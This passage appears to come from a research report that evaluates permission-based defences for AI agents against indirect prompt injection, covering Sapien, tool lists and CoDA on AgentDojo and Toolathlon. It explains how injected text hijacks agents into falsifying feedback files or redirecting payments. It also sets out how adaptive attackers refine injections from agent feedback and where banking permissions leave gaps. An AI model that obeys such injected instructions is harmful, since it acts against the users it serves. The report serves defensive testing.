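| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 67.6% | 35.4% |
| Toolathlon sample, Claude Opus 5 | 40 | 77.5% | 15.0% |
| Toolathlon sample, Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 70.0% | 37.5% |
| Toolathlon sample, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 65.0% | 22.5% |

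On AgentDojo, Sapien let through about 46 to 65 attacks, and the tool lists let through about 125 to 164. On the full Toolathlon suite, Sapien let through 75 and the tool lists about 143. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, raising the share of attacks blocked from 86% to 93% cuts the number that get through by about half, as does raising it from 32% to 65%, although the first improvement looks much smaller.

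Most of the attacks that Sapien admitted put harmful content into a call the user needed. In one Toolathlon task, the agent must compile interview feedback in a file, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a "strong hire". The shield has to let the agent write that file, and no simple test on the call's arguments can distinguish a true summary from a false one. Attacks of this general kind made up 82% of those admitted on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon. In the other 16% on Toolathlon, the generator could have written a tighter rule. For example, it often limited the agent to a folder when the task needed only one file.

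Some of the admitted attacks involve no tool call. One AgentDojo goal is to make the agent output a particular sentence, and it accounts for 36% of the attacks that Sapien admitted, or about 20 per model. Neither Sapien nor the tool lists can stop these attacks. Without these attacks, Sapien would have admitted roughly 26 to 45 and the tool lists 105 to 144, so Sapien's lead on attacks that a shield could stop is larger than the published figures suggest.

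### What the finer permissions cost

On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unshielded agents, and agents with tool lists completed up to two fewer. On the full Toolathlon suite, the success rate with Sapien was within 4% of the unshielded agent's. In the 20-task sample, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

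On Toolathlon, agents did better overall with Sapien than with tool lists, even though Sapien's permissions are stricter. Tiffany and colleagues give two reasons. A tool list must allow or forbid each tool outright, so its generator tends to leave out dangerous ones. The list is also fixed before the agent has read anything that might show which tools it needs. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to work through a to-do list that had arrived by email. The tool list left out send_email because the user hadn't mentioned sending anything, and the task failed because the email required a reply. Sapien set the permission after the agent had read the email, and allowed a message only to its sender.

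The other reason is that the agent can read its Sapien policy, which sets out the expected steps in order. On Toolathlon tasks that the agent completed both with and without Sapien, it needed about 20% fewer turns with Sapien.

Agents recovered from refusals much better on the long tasks. On Toolathlon, Sapien blocked about two calls per task, and the agent resolved 84% of these blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, it blocked 54 calls in 388 runs, but an allowed call followed in only 17 of those cases, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Those refusals mostly blocked the one call that would have completed the task, such as a change to a payment, and the agent had no other way to complete it.

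The main cost is time:

| Average time per task | No shield | Tool lists | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, range over four models | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The generator causes most of the delay. It took an average of 148 seconds to write a Toolathlon policy, compared with 28 seconds for a tool list. Checking a call with ordinary code took under a millisecond. An extra two minutes hardly matters for a ten-minute job, but few users would wait a minute for an agent to look up an appointment.

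### What this comparison leaves open

Both shields in this comparison used contextual permissions, one coarse and one fine, rather than a fixed permission list. The model wrote a new tool list for each request, so the list for an inbox summary could leave out send_money.

If a list of permitted tool names is the same for every task, it must include every tool the tasks need to avoid breaking any of them. Debenedetti and colleagues chose AgentDojo's tools by working out what its user tasks need, so such a list would permit almost every tool and stop very few attacks. Fixed rules about arguments, such as those in NOMOS, can do better.

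Debenedetti and colleagues also tested an early kind of per-task list, which the agent chose before reading any outside data. In 17% of their cases, the tools needed for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack. The newer lists let through 13% to 17% of a larger set of cases, so better models seem to have brought little improvement, which makes sense because a list of tool names cannot distinguish between two uses of the same tool.

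Several choices in the Sapien study affect the size of the gap:

- The permission generator is honest, and neither the user's request nor the tool documentation contains hostile text.
- The team denied every Toolathlon agent a general tool for running Python, so the results don't apply to an assistant that has one.
- Sapien had to limit which shell commands the agent could run. A list of names can only allow the shell or forbid it.
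- Sapien's generator reviewed and corrected its first draft, while the generator for the tool lists had only one attempt. Some of the improvement may come from the second look.
- The team wrote the Toolathlon attacks to misuse tools that the task needs, which is exactly where a tool list is weakest. This is a fair test of finer permissions, but real attackers may choose other goals.

### Adaptive attacks

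Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any one particular attack. Results in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) support this. The filters tested in the paper achieved perfect security on public benchmarks, but a stronger attack in the same paper got past every existing defence it was tried on. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries something, looks at how the system responds and changes approach. The attacker needs only one success, so this kind of attack tends to find the weakest part of a defence.

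*Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) used such attacks on agents built from diffusion language models. These models start with random or blank text and refine a whole passage over many steps, whereas most language models write one word after another. After each step, a system called CoDA finds the tool name and sensitive arguments in the model's current guess and rules out any values that the permissions forbid. The model then continues from the corrected guess. Because this check works inside the generation process, CoDA isn't strictly a shield, but its permissions serve the same purpose.

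The attacker starts with standard injections and runs the whole agent on each. A language model reads the record of each run and explains why the attack fell short. The attacker then uses that feedback to rewrite the most promising injections. It can try up to 100 different injections per case and sees only how the agent behaves.

Cardei and colleagues compared two sources of permissions. For one set, people revised and checked a model's draft over several rounds. For the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Opus 5 chose the permissions in a single attempt. Both sets were fixed before the attacks began, and the models that chose permissions never read an injection. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded against an agent built on DiffusionGemma:

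| Setting | No permissions, standard attacks | No permissions, adaptive attacks | Human-checked permissions, adaptive attacks | Model-chosen permissions, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 5.3% | 95.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Workspace | 0.2% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Travel | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Banking | 7.5% | 77.8% | 0% | 9.0–12.5% |

Nearly three quarters of the adaptive attacks succeeded against the unprotected travel agent, which a tester using only standard attacks would have judged perfectly safe.

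The attacks on the banking agent worked because the model-chosen permissions already allowed something harmful. The likely reason is a gap in CoDA's banking rules, which restrict a payment's recipient to values in the user's request but drop the restriction if the request doesn't contain a recipient. A request to pay the bill in a file would then allow any recipient. In the travel and workspace settings, where no attack succeeded, CoDA withholds the tool until it has an approved value.

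People found permissions that closed these gaps, perhaps partly because the permissions were stricter. Under attack, the banking agent completed 44.4% of its tasks with the human-checked permissions and 50.7% to 54.9% with the model-chosen ones. People used results from development tests to make some of their revisions, and Cardei and colleagues treat the human-checked permissions as an upper bound on quality that a deployed system may not reach.

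A second, weaker model, tested on a quarter of the cases, gave similar results. No attack succeeded with human-checked permissions. When models chose the permissions, 8.3% to 13.9% of attacks succeeded in banking. In Slack, 3.7% succeeded for two of the three models that chose permissions, which is probably a single attack.

A model's judgement can stop more attacks than exact enforcement of loose permissions. When Cardei and colleagues used a language model as a guardrail in place of CoDA, 6.3% of the adaptive banking attacks succeeded, fewer than with any of the model-chosen permissions. But the guardrail let some attacks through in Slack and the workspace, where CoDA stopped them all.

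Choosing the permissions took the models an average of 5 to 9 seconds and cost about 1 to 4 cents per task. These permissions are much simpler than Sapien's and consist mostly of a tool list and a choice of which standard restrictions to switch on.

Zero successful attacks in 100 attempts doesn't prove that the next attempt will fail. The better argument for CoDA is that, if the enforcement works, even an attacker who fully controls the model can choose only among permitted calls. The adaptive test checks whether the enforcement works in practice, while the hijacked-agent test checks what the permissions allow. A thorough evaluation would include both, along with a live test of ordinary tasks.

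### A checklist for reading a claimed result

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| What counts as a successful attack? | The harmful call ran, with the attacker's arguments. A request that the shield refused isn't a success, and neither is the user's own use of the same tool. |
| How did the agent do without the shield? | If almost no attacks succeeded, a low rate with the shield is weak evidence for it. |
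| Did the injections reach the agent? | The records should show the agent opening the planted text. |
| Could the attacker adapt? | The report should give the number of attempts and what the attacker knew about the defence. |
| Who wrote the permissions, and what had they seen? | The authors of *AgentCap* (2026) wrote their rules from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks, then froze them before the test runs. That prevents later adjustment to the results, but a deployed assistant also gets requests that nobody has seen in advance. |
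| What did the testers leave out? | Excluded tools and attacks can matter a lot, especially a tool that runs arbitrary code. |
| Did the alternatives get equal treatment? | Both shields should have the same model, the same information and the same number of attempts at writing permissions. |
| How many cases were there? | No successes in 43 attacks is compatible with a true rate of about 8%. By Shaw's calculation, reliably detecting a fall from 60% to 35% takes 62 attacks per group. Cases that share a user task also aren't independent, since one loose rule can admit several attacks. |
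| What happened to ordinary work? | Completed tasks, blocked calls and added time should come from the same version and settings of the shield as the security figure. |
| Which attacks remain? | An unwanted sentence in an answer and an emptied bank account each count as one success, so the average can hide the cases that matter most. |
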